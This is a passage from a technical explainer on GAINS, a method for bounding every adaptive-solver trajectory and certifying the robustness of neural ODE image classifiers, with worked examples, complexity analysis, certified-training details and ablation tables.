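The solver also has a minimum step size of 0.02. If another rejection would break either limit, the solver signals that it will miss the tolerance. It then fixes the step at its current size and accepts every remaining step without checking the error. In Zeqiri and colleagues' experiments, this happened only early in training.

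Without a minimum step size, a difficult input could make the solver halve its step indefinitely, and the list of pairs would be infinite. The minimum also limits the running time, since with T = 1 a trajectory has at most about 50 accepted steps. This limit helps against attacks that target the amount of computation instead of the prediction. *AntiNODE* (Haque, Chen and colleagues, 2023) built inputs that make neural ODE solvers do extra work and reported efficiency losses of up to 335%. The inputs also slowed down solvers and networks other than the ones used to create them.

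The first step size needs separate treatment, because ordinary software computes it from the input. During training, Zeqiri and colleagues start from the proposal

‖z(0)‖₁ / (100·‖g(z(0), 0)‖₁),

which is the step over which the state would change by 1% if it kept its initial rate. When either norm is close to zero, they use 10⁻⁵ instead. The solver tries a step of the proposed size and applies the ordinary, continuous update rule once to get h₀, a size that should pass the error test.

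At test time, this calculation would defeat the purpose of the CAS, because h₀ varies continuously with the image and all later step sizes are multiples or fractions of it. A verifier would also have to bound a quotient of two uncertain quantities, for which DeepPoly has only loose linear bounds. Zeqiri and colleagues therefore keep a running average h̄ during training, replacing it after each update with 0.9·h̄ + 0.1·h₀. At test time, every image starts with the final value of h̄. An image that needs a very different first step may take a few extra attempts before the solver reaches a suitable size.

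### What the coarser steps cost

Zeqiri and colleagues argue that a CAS needs at most α times as many steps as an ordinary adaptive solver. Where the ordinary solver would take a step of size h*, the CAS takes one between h*/α and h*, so α of its steps cover at least as much time. For α = 2, the average should be lower, at about 1.44 times as many steps if the CAS's step sizes are spread evenly between h*/2 and h* on a logarithmic scale.

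The argument assumes that the ordinary solver never changes its step size by more than a factor of α at once. Common software allows larger changes. One dopri5 implementation, documented in Docs.rs' *Struct ode_solvers::dopri5::Dopri5*, uses the limits mentioned earlier by default, so a step can grow up to tenfold or shrink to as little as a fifth.

Suppose g is constant, so that the error estimate is always zero, and both solvers start with h = 0.001. The ordinary solver finishes in four steps, of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and the remaining 0.889. The CAS can at most double its step each time, so it needs ten. These extra steps come from starting with a small h, and a good stored value of h̄ keeps their number low. Rejected attempts also add computation, since each requires new evaluations of g. When the error rises suddenly, an ordinary solver can cut its step to a fifth after one rejection, while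 a CAS with α = 2 needs three rejections to get that low.

The measured cost was modest. Zeqiri and colleagues compared ordinary dopri5 with its CAS version on the equation

dz/dt = z·cos(0.8·cos²(t) + t),

from t = 0 to 5, using 2,000 random starting values and eleven tolerances between 10⁻⁶ and 2.42. The two solvers had similar errors for the same average number of steps. This is an easy test, however. Zeqiri and colleagues call the equation nonlinear, but its right-hand side is proportional to z, so every exact solution is the same curve multiplied by z(0).

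They also trained classifiers with ordinary dopri5 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of clothing, and then replaced the solver with the CAS. They measured errors against the ordinary solver with a tolerance 100 times tighter. At equal tolerance the CAS tended to take more steps, but among images that needed the same number of steps, its errors were significantly smaller. That comparison somewhat favours the CAS. Because it takes more steps on a typical image, the images on which it needs, say, eight steps are probably easier than those on which the ordinary solver needs eight. The CAS also had smaller errors than the ordinary solver run at half the tolerance, which is more convincing because the ordinary solver then tended to take more steps.

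Swapping solvers after training can also sharply reduce accuracy, even when the new solver is equally or more precise, as *ResNet After All* found for neural ODEs trained with too coarse a solver. Zeqiri and colleagues therefore had to both train and test with each solver to compare accuracies. The table gives means and standard deviations over three training runs, measured on 1,000 test images.

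| Dataset and training | Test | Ordinary dopri5 (%) | CAS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | Clean images | 99.2 ± 0.1 | 98.8 ± 0.4 |
| MNIST, adversarial | Clean images | 99.2 ± 0.2 | 99.2 ± 0.1 |
| MNIST, adversarial | PGD, ε = 0.1 | 95.9 ± 0.2 | 95.4 ± 0.4 |
| MNIST, adversarial | PGD, ε = 0.2 | 54.6 ± 2.4 | 59.4 ± 3.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, standard | Clean images | 90.3 ± 0.4 | 88.6 ± 1.2 |
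| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | Clean images | 80.8 ± 0.5 | 80.9 ± 0.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | PGD, ε = 0.15 | 53.6 ± 3.1 | 47.1 ± 3.7 |

Zeqiri and colleagues report that the one-standard-deviation ranges overlap in every setting and call the differences statistically insignificant. On the rounded figures, the ranges for standard training on Fashion-MNIST do not quite overlap, since the ordinary solver's starts at 89.9% and the CAS's ends at 89.8%. With only three runs, a gap of this size could easily be chance, but a real loss of one or two percentage points cannot be ruled out either.

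### An attack on the solver's steps

The attack described earlier, by Zeqiri and colleagues, showed that the steps of a CAS still depend on the image. The attack uses PGD to push the error estimates of the first two steps, δ₁ and δ₂, across the nearest threshold. The thresholds are 1/32 and 1, and their midpoint is about 0.52, so the attack raises an estimate that is below 1/32 or between 0.52 and 1, and lowers it otherwise.

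The attack runs in up to seven versions on each image, with 100 iterations per version. One version uses δ₁ alone, one uses δ₂ alone, one uses their sum, and the other four switch between the two estimates. The attack succeeds as soon as any version finds an allowed image with a different solver trajectory.

The next table shows the percentage of 1,000 MNIST test images for which the attack succeeded. GAINS (Graph-based Abstract Interpretation for Neural ODEs) is Zeqiri and colleagues' method for bounding and training networks with a CAS.

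| Training | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Adversarial, radius 0.11 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GAINS, radius 0.11 | 73.4 | 86.3 | 95.5 |
| GAINS, radius 0.22 | 65.2 | 75.3 | 82.2 |

Adversarial training did not protect against the attack. It trains the network to classify perturbed images correctly, which the network can do even when the solver's steps change. GAINS training reduced the success rate, plausibly because it narrows the range of states that perturbed images can reach, and therefore the range of error estimates. As with any attack, these success rates are only lower bounds on vulnerability.

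A prediction can stay correct even when the solver's trajectory changes. At a radius of 0.1, the networks trained with GAINS at radius 0.22 had a certified accuracy of 86.8% on the same 1,000 images, and the attack changed the trajectory for 65.2% of them. So for at least 52% of the images, the attack changed the trajectory but the prediction is provably correct throughout the allowed region.

### Why one trajectory is not enough

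A verifier is sound if it never certifies an image that an allowed perturbation can make the network misclassify. Recording the solver's steps on the original image and verifying the network with those steps fixed may not be sound, because an adaptive solver can take different steps on a perturbed image.

The one-dimensional example shows how such a proof can fail. Suppose the original input is 0.95, the perturbation radius is 0.1, and integration stops at T = 0.2. At 0.95 the CAS takes one Euler step of 0.2, which multiplies the input by 1.2. With this step fixed, the largest possible output is 1.05 × 1.2 = 1.26. If the predicted class changes at 1.265, the shortcut certifies the input. But for inputs above 1 the CAS rejects the long step and takes two steps of 0.1, which multiply the input by 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. The input 1.05 then gives 1.2705, and the predicted class changes.

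The two outputs are close because both approximate the same exact solution. A safety margin based on the solver's tolerance would not justify the shortcut, because the tolerance does not bound the true error. Ranocha and Giesselmann describe error estimates that give a rigorous bound by measuring how far the numerical path departs from the differential equation. These estimates take more computation, and the bound contains a factor e^(LT) like the one in Grönwall's inequality.

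A sound certificate for the classifier as it runs must therefore cover every trajectory that an allowed image can produce. With three options per attempt, ten attempts can produce 59,049 sequences. GAINS merges trajectories that reach the same integration time with the same step size, so it doesn't have to follow each one separately.

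## Bounding every path the solver can take

To certify an image, GAINS runs the solver once on the set of all states that the allowed perturbed versions of the image can produce. Bound propagation through the encoder turns these images into a box Z, which holds a lower and an upper bound for each of the 512 numbers in z(0). Different points in this box may lead the CAS to take different steps. Zeqiri and colleagues track these steps with a trajectory graph. Its vertices are (time, step size) pairs, and an edge joins two pairs if one attempted step can lead from the first to the second. Each vertex also stores bounds on the state z(t) of every solver run that passes through it.

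### Building the graph

The basic operation is an abstract solver step, which is an ordinary solver step computed with bounds in place of numbers. A solver step only adds up weighted evaluations of g, so interval bound propagation works on it without any changes. The step yields bounds on the next state and on the error estimate δ. GAINS builds the graph as follows:

1. Start with the vertex (0, h₀), where h₀ is the stored first step size, and give it the box Z.
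2. Among the vertices that still need processing, choose the one with the earliest time. If several share that time, choose the one with the largest step.
3. Take an abstract solver step from this vertex and find every update (increase, keep or decrease) that the CAS rule allows for some δ within the bounds.
4. Draw an edge to the resulting vertex for each of these updates. After an accepted step, the edge carries the bounds on the new state. After a rejected step, it carries the old bounds, because the solver returns to where it was.
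5. If the resulting vertex already exists, widen its box to the smallest one that contains both the old and the new bounds, called the hull.
6. Continue until every path has reached the final vertex (T, 0).

When more than one update is possible, the trajectory splits. Merging in the fifth step keeps these splits from multiplying. The solver's next attempt depends only on its current time, step size and state, so two runs that reach the same time and step size by different routes can share a vertex, as long as its box contains both of their states.

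The processing order ensures that a box is complete before GAINS uses it. An accepted step moves forward in time, and a rejected step stays at the same time with a smaller step size, so every edge leads to a vertex later in the order. In any other order, a box could grow after GAINS had already stepped from it, and GAINS would have to repeat the work.

Splits are hard to avoid in a classifier because δ is a sum over all 512 coordinates. With a tolerance of 0.005, the solver accepts a step only if its two estimates differ by less than about 0.00001 per coordinate on average. Small inaccuracies in the bounds on each coordinate add up, so the range for δ can easily contain a threshold.

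### A graph worked out by hand

As a one-dimensional example, let g(z) = −z, with z(0) between 0.9 and 1.1, T = 1, a first step of 1/2 and a tolerance of 0.12. The solver again compares Euler's method with Heun's, so p = 2, but this time it continues from Heun's estimate. With α = 2, the thresholds for δ are 1/4 and 1.

For a single input, Euler's estimate is (1 − h)z and Heun's is (1 − h + h²/2)z. They differ by h²z/2, which gives δ = h²z/0.24. On the first attempt, δ ranges from 0.94 to 1.15. Because this range includes values below and above 1, the solver keeps the step size for some inputs and rejects the step for others.

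Interval arithmetic arrives at the same two options with wider ranges. It follows the solver's calculation line by line:

- The slope at the start, k₁ = −z, lies in [−1.1, −0.9].
- Euler's end point, z + k₁/2, lies in [0.35, 0.65].
- The slope there, k₂, lies in [−0.65, −0.35].
- Heun's estimate, z + (k₁ + k₂)/4, lies in [0.4625, 0.7875].

The exact result is 0.625z, which lies in [0.5625, 0.6875], so the interval is 2.6 times as wide as necessary. Interval arithmetic loses precision here in the same way as in the earlier Euler-step example. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) analyses this loss, known as the wrapping effect, and finds that interval bounds are far from optimal even in networks with linear activations.

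GAINS next processes (0, 1/4), the vertex for inputs whose first attempt failed. The exact range of δ here is 0.234 to 0.286, which straddles 1/4, so the solver can keep or increase its step size. The next table lists the whole graph in processing order, with all bounds computed by interval arithmetic.

| Vertex (t, h) | Bounds on z(t) | Bounds on δ | Next vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1/2) | [0.900, 1.100] | [0.52, 1.56] | (1/2, 1/2), (0, 1/4) |
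| (0, 1/4) | [0.900, 1.100] | [0.03, 0.49] | (1/4, 1/2), (1/4, 1/4) |
| (1/4, 1/2) | [0.653, 0.909] | [0.15, 1.48] | (3/4, 1/4), (1/4, 1/4) |
| (1/4, 1/4) | [0.653, 0.909] | [0, 0.50] | (1/2, 1/2), (1/2, 1/4) |
| (1/2, 1/2) | [0.446, 0.788] | [0, 1.53] | (1, 0), (1/2, 1/4) |
| (1/2, 1/4) | [0.446, 0.788] | [0, 0.56] | (3/4, 1/4) |
| (3/4, 1/4) | [0.263, 0.701] | [0, 0.64] | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | [0.096, 0.663] | | |

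Two routes merge at the vertex (1/2, 1/2). The direct route from the start gives the interval [0.4625, 0.7875], and the route through two steps of 1/4 gives [0.446, 0.775]. Their hull is [0.446, 0.788]. Because of such merges, seven abstract steps cover all nine paths through the graph. Clipping reduces the number of vertices further. For example, keeping and doubling the step size from (1/4, 1/2) both lead to (3/4, 1/4), because only a quarter of the time span is then left.

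Only two of the nine paths occur for real inputs. For inputs up to 0.96, the solver takes two steps of 1/2. For inputs above 0.96, its first attempt fails, and it then takes two steps of 1/4 and one of 1/2. The outputs range from 0.352 to 0.420, and the interval bounds are about eight times as wide as that range.

Loose intervals cause some of the extra paths. At (1/4, 1/2), for instance, the interval for δ allows all three updates, although δ would lie between 0.73 and 0.90 if the bounds on z(0) were propagated exactly. Wide bounds on the state widen the bounds on δ, which allows more branches, and merging those branches can widen the bounds on the state again.

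The vertex (1/4, 1/2) itself has a different cause. The verifier sends the whole range from 0.9 to 1.1 along each edge, including inputs that would have taken the other edge. No input can actually reach this vertex, because it would have to fail the first attempt with δ > 1 and then have δ ≤ 1/4 at half the step size, and halving the step divides δ by exactly four here.

### Linear bounds on alternative paths

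Interval bounds can be enough to certify an image, but linear bounds are usually tighter. To compute them, GAINS first builds the trajectory graph and then works backwards from its final vertex. It starts with the quantity y to be bounded, such as the difference between two logits, written as a linear function of z(T). It then replaces z(T) with linear bounds in terms of the state one vertex earlier. This substitution passes through every evaluation of g if the edge represents an accepted step, and changes nothing if the step was rejected. Repeating this along every edge back to the start bounds y in terms of z(0).

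Ordinary linear bound propagation already handles graphs in which one layer feeds several others. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) describes a general method. It stores each node's coefficients in the bound on the output and passes them back to that node's predecessors. If a node feeds two later layers, their contributions are added, since both layers affect the same output. In a residual block, for example, the input reaches the output both directly and through f.

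In a trajectory graph, each input follows only one of the edges leaving a vertex, and the verifier generally cannot determine which. Suppose one edge gives the upper bound y ≤ u₁(z) and another gives y ≤ u₂(z). Each bound holds only for inputs that follow its own edge, so adding the bounds would be meaningless, and taking the smaller one could be wrong for inputs that follow the other edge. The safe upper bound is max(u₁(z), u₂(z)), but this maximum is generally not linear, so backward substitution cannot continue with it directly.

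Zeqiri and colleagues call this the linear constraint aggregation problem, or LCAP. Given m upper bounds aʲ·z + cʲ, the task is to find a single linear function a·z + c that

- minimises the integral of a·z + c over the box,
- satisfies a·z + c ≥ aʲ·z + cʲ for every j and every z in the box.

The integral of a linear function over a box equals the box's volume times the function's value at the centre. The task is therefore to find the linear function that is lowest at the centre while staying above all the given bounds throughout the box. Because all the functions are linear, checking the corners of the box is enough, which turns the problem into a linear program. But a box in 512 dimensions has 2⁵¹² corners, about 10¹⁵⁴. Lower bounds lead to the same problem with the signs reversed.

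### CURLS

The solution that Zeqiri and colleagues propose, CURLS (Constraint Unification via ReLU Simplification), rests on the identity

max(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + ReLU(u₂ − u₁).

If u₂ is larger, the ReLU adds the difference, and otherwise it adds nothing. A linear verifier can already handle the maximum in this form. The difference u₂ − u₁ is a linear function of z, so its lowest and highest values over the box, l and u, are easy to compute one coordinate at a time. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, one bound is always the larger, and CURLS keeps that one. If the sign can change, CURLS replaces the ReLU with the usual upper line through its two end points.

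For example, let z lie in [0, 1], with u₁ = z and u₂ = 0.5z + 0.2. The difference is 0.2 − 0.5z, which ranges from −0.3 to 0.2. The upper line for a ReLU with input d in this range is

0.2·(d + 0.3)/0.5 = 0.4d + 0.12.

Substituting d = 0.2 − 0.5z gives 0.2 − 0.2z, and adding u₁ gives the merged bound 0.8z + 0.2. It equals the larger of the two original bounds at both ends of the interval. It is loosest at z = 0.4, where both original bounds equal 0.4 and the merged bound equals 0.52.

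No linear function could do better in this example, because CURLS solves the LCAP optimally for any two bounds over a box in any number of dimensions. The difference u₂ − u₁ takes its lowest and highest values at two opposite corners, and the merged function equals the true maximum at both. Any other valid linear function must be at least as high at these two corners. It is therefore at least as high at the centre, where a linear function's value is the average of its values at any two opposite corners.

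With three or more bounds, CURLS merges the first two, merges the result with the third, and so on. This can lose precision because each merged function may lie above the original bounds at other corners, and the next merge has to stay above that function. A vertex has at most three outgoing edges, so a verifier that works through the vertices in reverse order and merges at each one never combines more than three bounds on the same quantity at once.

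Zeqiri and colleagues compared CURLS with a linear-programming method on sets of four random upper bounds in 5 to 100 dimensions. They generated bounds with similar coefficients because bounds on the same quantity should resemble each other. The linear-programming method first samples eight corners per dimension and finds the best function for those. It then searches for corners where this function falls below one of the bounds, adds them and nearby corners to the sample, and solves again. If the function is still invalid after 50 rounds, the method adds a constant to make it valid.

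In up to 75 dimensions, linear programming gave tighter results than CURLS but took about 100,000 times as long. In higher dimensions, CURLS was both faster and tighter. Sampling probably explains the reversal, since a complete linear program would always be at least as tight as CURLS. Speed matters because certifying one input involves solving several hundred of these problems, in up to 512 dimensions.

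In the worked example, the linear bounds recover most of the precision that the intervals lose. Every solver step multiplies z by a constant, so the linear bounds along each path are exact. For all nine paths in the table, the product of these constants lies between 0.3725 and 0.3906. Since z is positive, merging keeps the largest product for the upper bound and the smallest for the lower bound. The output therefore lies between 0.3725 × 0.9 ≈ 0.335 and 0.3906 × 1.1 ≈ 0.430.

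The graph can also be built with linear bounds from the start. The bounds on δ are then tight enough to rule out (1/2, 1/4), and only three paths remain.

| Method | Bounds on the output |
|---|---|
| Intervals throughout | [0.096, 0.663] |
| Graph from intervals, then linear bounds | [0.335, 0.430] |
| Linear bounds throughout | [0.343, 0.430] |
| True range | [0.352, 0.420] |

The gap between the last two rows remains because the verifier sends all inputs along both edges at the first split. Building the graph with linear bounds instead of intervals makes little difference here, but it should make more in a classifier, where the lines that enclose each ReLU also depend on the bounds computed earlier.

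### How large the graph can get

The number of trajectories can triple with every attempt, but the number of vertices grows much more slowly. Zeqiri and colleagues derive a limit on the number of vertices by arranging them in rows, one for each step size.

Let h_min be the smallest step size allowed. Because the solver's times fall on a shared grid, each row has at most T/h_min vertices. The step sizes lie between h_min and T, and each is α times the one before, so there are about log(T/h_min)/log α rows. Multiplying the two gives

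V ≈ (T/h_min) · log(T/h_min)/log α,

where V is the number of vertices. With h_min and α held constant, V is O(T log T), which means that it grows at most in proportion to T log T.

The image classifiers use T = 1, h_min = 0.02 and α = 2. This gives at most 50 vertices per row and about 5.64 rows, so V is about 282. The number of rows must be whole, so a strict count would allow six rows and 300 vertices. Clipped steps near the end can add a few more vertices for each time on the grid.

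The formula depends on T and h_min only through their ratio, so halving the minimum step size enlarges the graph exactly as much as doubling T. Here, either change would raise the limit from 282 to about 664. An image classifier has a fixed T, so the minimum step size is the setting that matters in practice.

Zeqiri and colleagues bound the running time using the number of vertices. A graph with V vertices has at most V(V − 1)/2 edges, and they count each edge as one solver step, which gives their stated limit of O(T² log² T) steps. For 282 vertices, V(V − 1)/2 is about 39,600.

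This limit is correct but much higher than necessary for the graph itself. The CAS rule offers three updates, so each vertex has at most three outgoing edges, and 282 vertices have at most 846. All the edges out of a vertex come from the same abstract solver step, so building the graph with intervals takes only one abstract step per vertex, or O(T log T) in total. Since interval bounds need about twice the computation of an ordinary pass through a network, building the graph takes at most as much computation as roughly 600 ordinary solver steps.

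The time needed to compute linear bounds can still grow quadratically. A single backward pass from the final vertex visits each edge once, so its running time also grows like T log T. But if GAINS uses linear bounds to build the graph, it needs them at every vertex to find the range of δ, and within every step to enclose the ReLUs. Each calculation requires its own backward pass to the start. These passes get longer for later vertices, until they cover nearly the whole graph, so the total time grows in proportion to V². This matches the stated O(T² log² T), but the growth comes from the repeated passes rather than the number of edges.

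Ordinary networks have the same problem. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* gives the time complexity of CROWN as O(m²n³) for m layers of n neurons each. The m² factor appears because CROWN must first compute bounds for every earlier layer. Using intervals for those earlier bounds would avoid the quadratic growth but give looser bounds overall.

These counts also treat the computation per solver step as fixed. In the MNIST classifier, g has two ReLU layers and each Dormand–Prince step evaluates g six times, so a backward pass must go through twelve ReLU layers for every accepted step.

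### Interval bounds, linear bounds and both

GAINS keeps the tighter of the interval and linear bounds for each neuron. It also repeats the linear calculation with the lower slope λ set to 0 for every ReLU, and again with λ set to 1, because the best slope depends on the quantity being bounded. For example, if z lies in [−1, 1], the smallest value of ReLU(z) is 0. Slope 0 gives this exactly, while slope 1 gives a lower bound of −1. The smallest value of ReLU(z) − z is also 0, but here slope 1 is exact and slope 0 gives −1. All of these bounds are valid, so GAINS can use the tightest.

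Zeqiri and colleagues tried to certify 1,000 Fashion-MNIST test images with the full method, with linear bounds alone and with interval bounds alone, using the trajectory graph in each case. At a perturbation radius of 0.15, the full method certified 13.3% of the images for networks trained with GAINS at a radius of 0.11, and 55.0% for networks trained at 0.16. For both training radii, linear bounds alone certified fewer images, and interval bounds alone certified the fewest.

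Linear bounds outperformed interval bounds even though GAINS trains with interval bounds, which should favour intervals. This result also supports using CURLS, because linear bounds need a way to merge constraints at every split.

In a second test, Zeqiri and colleagues compared the bounds directly. They took a network trained at radius 0.16, computed lower bounds on the differences between logits for the same number of images, and compared these with the worst differences that PGD found in 200 steps. The true worst case lies between the two, so a small gap shows that the bounds are tight. The combined method gave clearly smaller gaps than either kind of bound on its own. Since the attack was the same for all of them, the improvement must come from the bounds.

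### Sound but incomplete

GAINS is sound because the graph covers every run of the solver. The proof is by induction on the solver's attempts. At the start, the state of every allowed image lies in the box Z. Suppose a run has reached some vertex and its state lies in that vertex's box. The abstract solver step then contains both the run's next state and its error estimate, so the graph has an edge for the update the solver chooses, and that edge leads to a vertex whose box contains the next state. The final box therefore contains the output for every allowed image. Backward substitution preserves this guarantee because every ReLU line and every merged constraint encloses what it replaces.

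An image is certified if the lower bounds on the correct logit minus each other logit are all positive. The proof covers the classifier as it runs, with its CAS and stored first step, so it requires no estimate of the solver's error. It does not cover the exact solution of the differential equation or a classifier that uses a different solver.

The argument assumes exact arithmetic. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* reports preliminary experiments in which several leading verifiers gave unsound results because of rounding errors. It proposes a solver for graphics processors that rounds interval bounds safely. Rounding needs more care with an adaptive ODE solver because the solver has thresholds. If the true upper bound on δ is slightly above 1 and rounding lowers it to 1, the verifier may omit a whole branch of the graph.

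GAINS is incomplete, meaning it can fail to certify a robust image. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the predicted class changes when the output falls below 0.35. All true outputs are at least 0.352, so every input is safe, but the best lower bound was 0.343, so the proof fails. A failed proof doesn't produce an adversarial image either, so whether the image is robust remains unknown.

The bounds can also become too wide to use. Besides image classifiers, GAINS can analyse neural ODEs that forecast medical measurements over time. In the notes to their code, Zeqiri and colleagues warn users to expect certification to fail for normally trained forecasting models because the numbers overflow.

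Complete verifiers for ordinary networks combine fast bound propagation with branch and bound, as *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) describes. When the first bounds are inconclusive, branch and bound splits uncertain neurons into separate cases and computes tighter bounds for each.

A verifier for a neural ODE could also split inputs by the solver's decisions. In the worked example, it could send only inputs up to 0.96 along the edge for an accepted first step and only inputs above 0.96 along the edge for a rejected one. Linear bounds would then give the true output range of 0.352 to 0.420. This split is easy in one dimension because the condition δ ≤ 1 reduces to a limit on z. In a classifier, δ depends on all 512 coordinates through several evaluations of g, and the inputs that satisfy the condition no longer form a box.

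## Training a classifier so that GAINS can certify it

GAINS can analyse any neural ODE that runs on a CAS, but the bounds it computes for a normally trained classifier are far too wide to certify robustness. When Zeqiri and colleagues trained the small MNIST classifier normally, it reached 98.8% accuracy on clean test images, but GAINS certified none of them at a perturbation radius of 0.1. Getting certificates requires training the network on the bounds themselves, as in certified training of ordinary networks.

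Zeqiri and colleagues train on interval bounds alone and follow at most κ trajectories per image, because building the full trajectory graph for every training image would take too much computation. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so 100 epochs (passes through the data) would require six million graphs, each with up to about 300 vertices and an abstract solver step at almost every vertex. Computing gradients would also require storing the intermediate results of all these steps. The graphs would probably be largest early in training, when the bounds are widest and the solver's path splits most often.

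### Which trajectories the training follows

The nominal trajectory is the one the solver takes for the unperturbed image. To sample others, the training procedure sends the box of perturbed states through the solver, one abstract step at a time. If the bounds on δ allow only one update, the procedure makes that update. If they allow several, it picks one at random and stores the current vertex as a checkpoint. Once it reaches the final time, it returns to a checkpoint and continues from there to produce another trajectory. It stops when it has κ trajectories or no checkpoints remain.

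An index measures how far a path has moved away from the nominal trajectory. Each update has a value of 0 if it shrinks the step, 1 if it keeps the step and 2 if it enlarges it. For each vertex on the path, the procedure takes the value of the path's update and subtracts the value of the update at the nearest vertex of the nominal trajectory. The index is the sum of these differences. If it is positive, the path has tended towards larger steps than the nominal trajectory, and the procedure gives priority to shrinking the next step. If it is negative, the procedure gives priority to enlarging the step, and if it is zero, to the nominal trajectory's own update.

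The preferred update has probability 1 − 2q, and each of the other two has probability q. For the first 10 epochs q is 0.15, so the preferred update has a 70% chance. By epoch 80 q has risen to 0.33, and all three updates are about equally likely. Sampling therefore stays close to the nominal trajectory at first and later spreads over the graph. The choice of checkpoints adds to the spread because it favours early branching points and parts of the graph that the saved trajectories do not cover. The limit κ is 2 for the first 25 epochs, 8 from epoch 51 to epoch 65, and 4 otherwise.

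### A training loss without a guarantee

Certified training normally minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. With sampled trajectories, the loss is not guaranteed to be an upper bound, because the worst perturbed image may follow a trajectory that the procedure did not sample. In the earlier example with g(z) = z and an input of 0.95, some perturbed inputs take shorter steps than the nominal trajectory and reach outputs above the bound computed along it, so a loss based on that bound would be too low.

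Often the bounds along one trajectory are loose enough to cover the others. In the example with g(z) = −z and inputs from 0.9 to 1.1, the solver takes two steps of 1/4 and one of 1/2 for the nominal input 1.0. Interval arithmetic along this single path bounds the output by [0.115, 0.648], compared with [0.096, 0.663] for the full graph. The true outputs lie between 0.352 and 0.420, so interval arithmetic widens the bounds far more than leaving out the other eight paths changes them.

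The final certificate is still sound because, after training, GAINS builds the complete graph for each test image and adds linear bounds. A training loss that is too low can therefore reduce the number of certified images, but it cannot lead to a false certificate.

Other methods give up the strict upper bound on purpose. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best methods of the time for ordinary networks all combined interval bounds with adversarial training. One of these, SABR, propagates only a small box around an adversarial example instead of the whole perturbation region. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, SABR raised the certified accuracy of a small convolutional network from 51.3% to 57.7% and its clean accuracy from 63.0% to 75.6%. Zeqiri and colleagues leave out trajectories for a different reason,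 to save computation, and they did not try SABR's smaller boxes.

### The loss, the growing radius and the warm-up

For classification, the training loss is

(1 − (2/3)·ε′/ε_train)·L_std + (2/3)·(ε′/ε_train)·L_rob + 0.01·‖u − l‖₁.

Here ε_train is the training radius and ε′ is the radius in the current epoch. L_std is the cross-entropy on the unperturbed image, and L_rob is the same loss computed from the worst-case logits that the sampled bounds allow. The vectors u and l hold the upper and lower bounds on the output.

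The radius ε′ grows from zero to ε_train during the first 60 epochs and stays there for the last 40. The loss thus starts as an ordinary classification loss, apart from the small third term, and ends with a weight of one third on the clean image and two thirds on the worst case. Gowal and colleagues ended with equal weights. The third term penalises wide bounds directly, and it still has an effect on images with a large worst-case margin, where L_rob is almost flat.

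The main training follows a 50-epoch warm-up with a different solver, Euler's method with a fixed step of 1/2. Every image takes the same two steps, so no sampling is needed, and each step evaluates g once instead of six times. The perturbation radius grows to only 1/255 during the warm-up. Zeqiri and colleagues then switch to the CAS, reset the radius to zero and start the 100 epochs of main training. The switch could reduce accuracy at first, but the network has all of the main training to adapt to the new solver.

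A result by Mao and colleagues suggests why a short computation is a better starting point. They define the tightness of interval bounds as the width of the smallest box that contains all outputs, divided by the width of the box from interval propagation. Tightness ranges from near 0, where the bounds are useless, to 1, where they are as good as a box can be. For linear networks with random weights, they proved that tightness falls exponentially with depth. Even a single pair of layers with 500 neurons between them has a tightness of 0.056. The two Euler steps of the warm-up apply four convolutions in total, while a single Dormand–Prince step applies twelve. The theorem covers plain stacks of layers, not solver steps that add their result to the state, so it is only a rough guide here.

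### Which parts of the procedure matter

Zeqiri and colleagues varied the procedure on Fashion-MNIST with a training radius of 0.16. The table gives means and standard deviations in percent. The first row is the standard setting, which uses 2, 4 or 8 trajectories, stacks them, and raises q from 0.15 to 0.33. The other rows each differ from it only in the setting named.

| Setting | Clean | Certified, ε = 0.1 | Certified, ε = 0.15 |
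|---|---|---|---|
| Standard setting | 71.5 ± 1.7 | 61.2 ± 2.7 | 54.8 ± 4.1 |
| Average the bounds | 71.0 ± 0.4 | 60.0 ± 1.4 | 52.8 ± 0.9 |
| Use the loosest bounds | 69.0 ± 1.5 | 57.9 ± 2.1 | 50.9 ± 2.1 |
| q fixed at 0.15 | 70.8 ± 1.2 | 60.1 ± 0.7 | 53.6 ± 0.6 |
| q fixed at 0.33 | 68.5 ± 0.7 | 57.8 ± 1.8 | 50.9 ± 2.9 |
| q from 0.15 to 0.40 | 68.1 ± 2.6 | 56.4 ± 4.6 | 49.6 ± 5.2 |
| Nominal trajectory only | 71.5 ± 1.5 | 60.7 ± 1.2 | 54.1 ± 1.0 |
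| One sampled trajectory | 69.0 ± 1.6 | 57.8 ± 3.0 | 51.0 ± 3.7 |
| Four trajectories throughout | 71.8 ± 0.9 | 62.2 ± 1.0 | 54.7 ± 1.5 |
| 2, 4 or 8, always with the nominal one | 70.7 ± 1.5 | 60.2 ± 1.8 | 53.2 ± 1.6 |
| Four, always with the nominal one | 69.9 ± 2.0 | 59.2 ± 2.6 | 53.4 ± 3.9 |

Each sampled trajectory gives its own bounds on z(T), and training has to combine them. Stacking treats each set of bounds as a separate training example, as if the batch were κ times as large. Averaging takes the mean of the bounds for each neuron. The third option takes the loosest bounds for each neuron. Only this option is certain to cover every sampled trajectory, but it gave the lowest certified accuracy. Zeqiri and colleagues attribute this to lost gradient information, since only the trajectory that sets the minimum or maximum for a neuron receives a gradient. They probably trained the published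 networks by stacking, although their description of the loss suggests they used the loosest bounds. The stacked variant has the same clean accuracy as their main result.

The schedule for q had a similar effect. Sampling almost uniformly from the beginning lowered certified accuracy by about three to four percentage points compared with the standard setting. Zeqiri and colleagues suspect that training then focuses too much on trajectories that exist only because the bounds are loose. Ending at q = 0.40 gave even worse results. At that value the preferred update has only a 20% chance, so sampling moves away from the nominal trajectory.

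One variant follows only the nominal trajectory during training. It certified 60.7% of images at a radius of 0.1 and 54.1% at 0.15, compared with 61.2% and 54.8% for the standard setting. These differences are well within the variation between runs. The trajectory graph is necessary for a sound certificate, but these results suggest that training on the nominal trajectory alone would certify almost as many images with a fraction of the computation.

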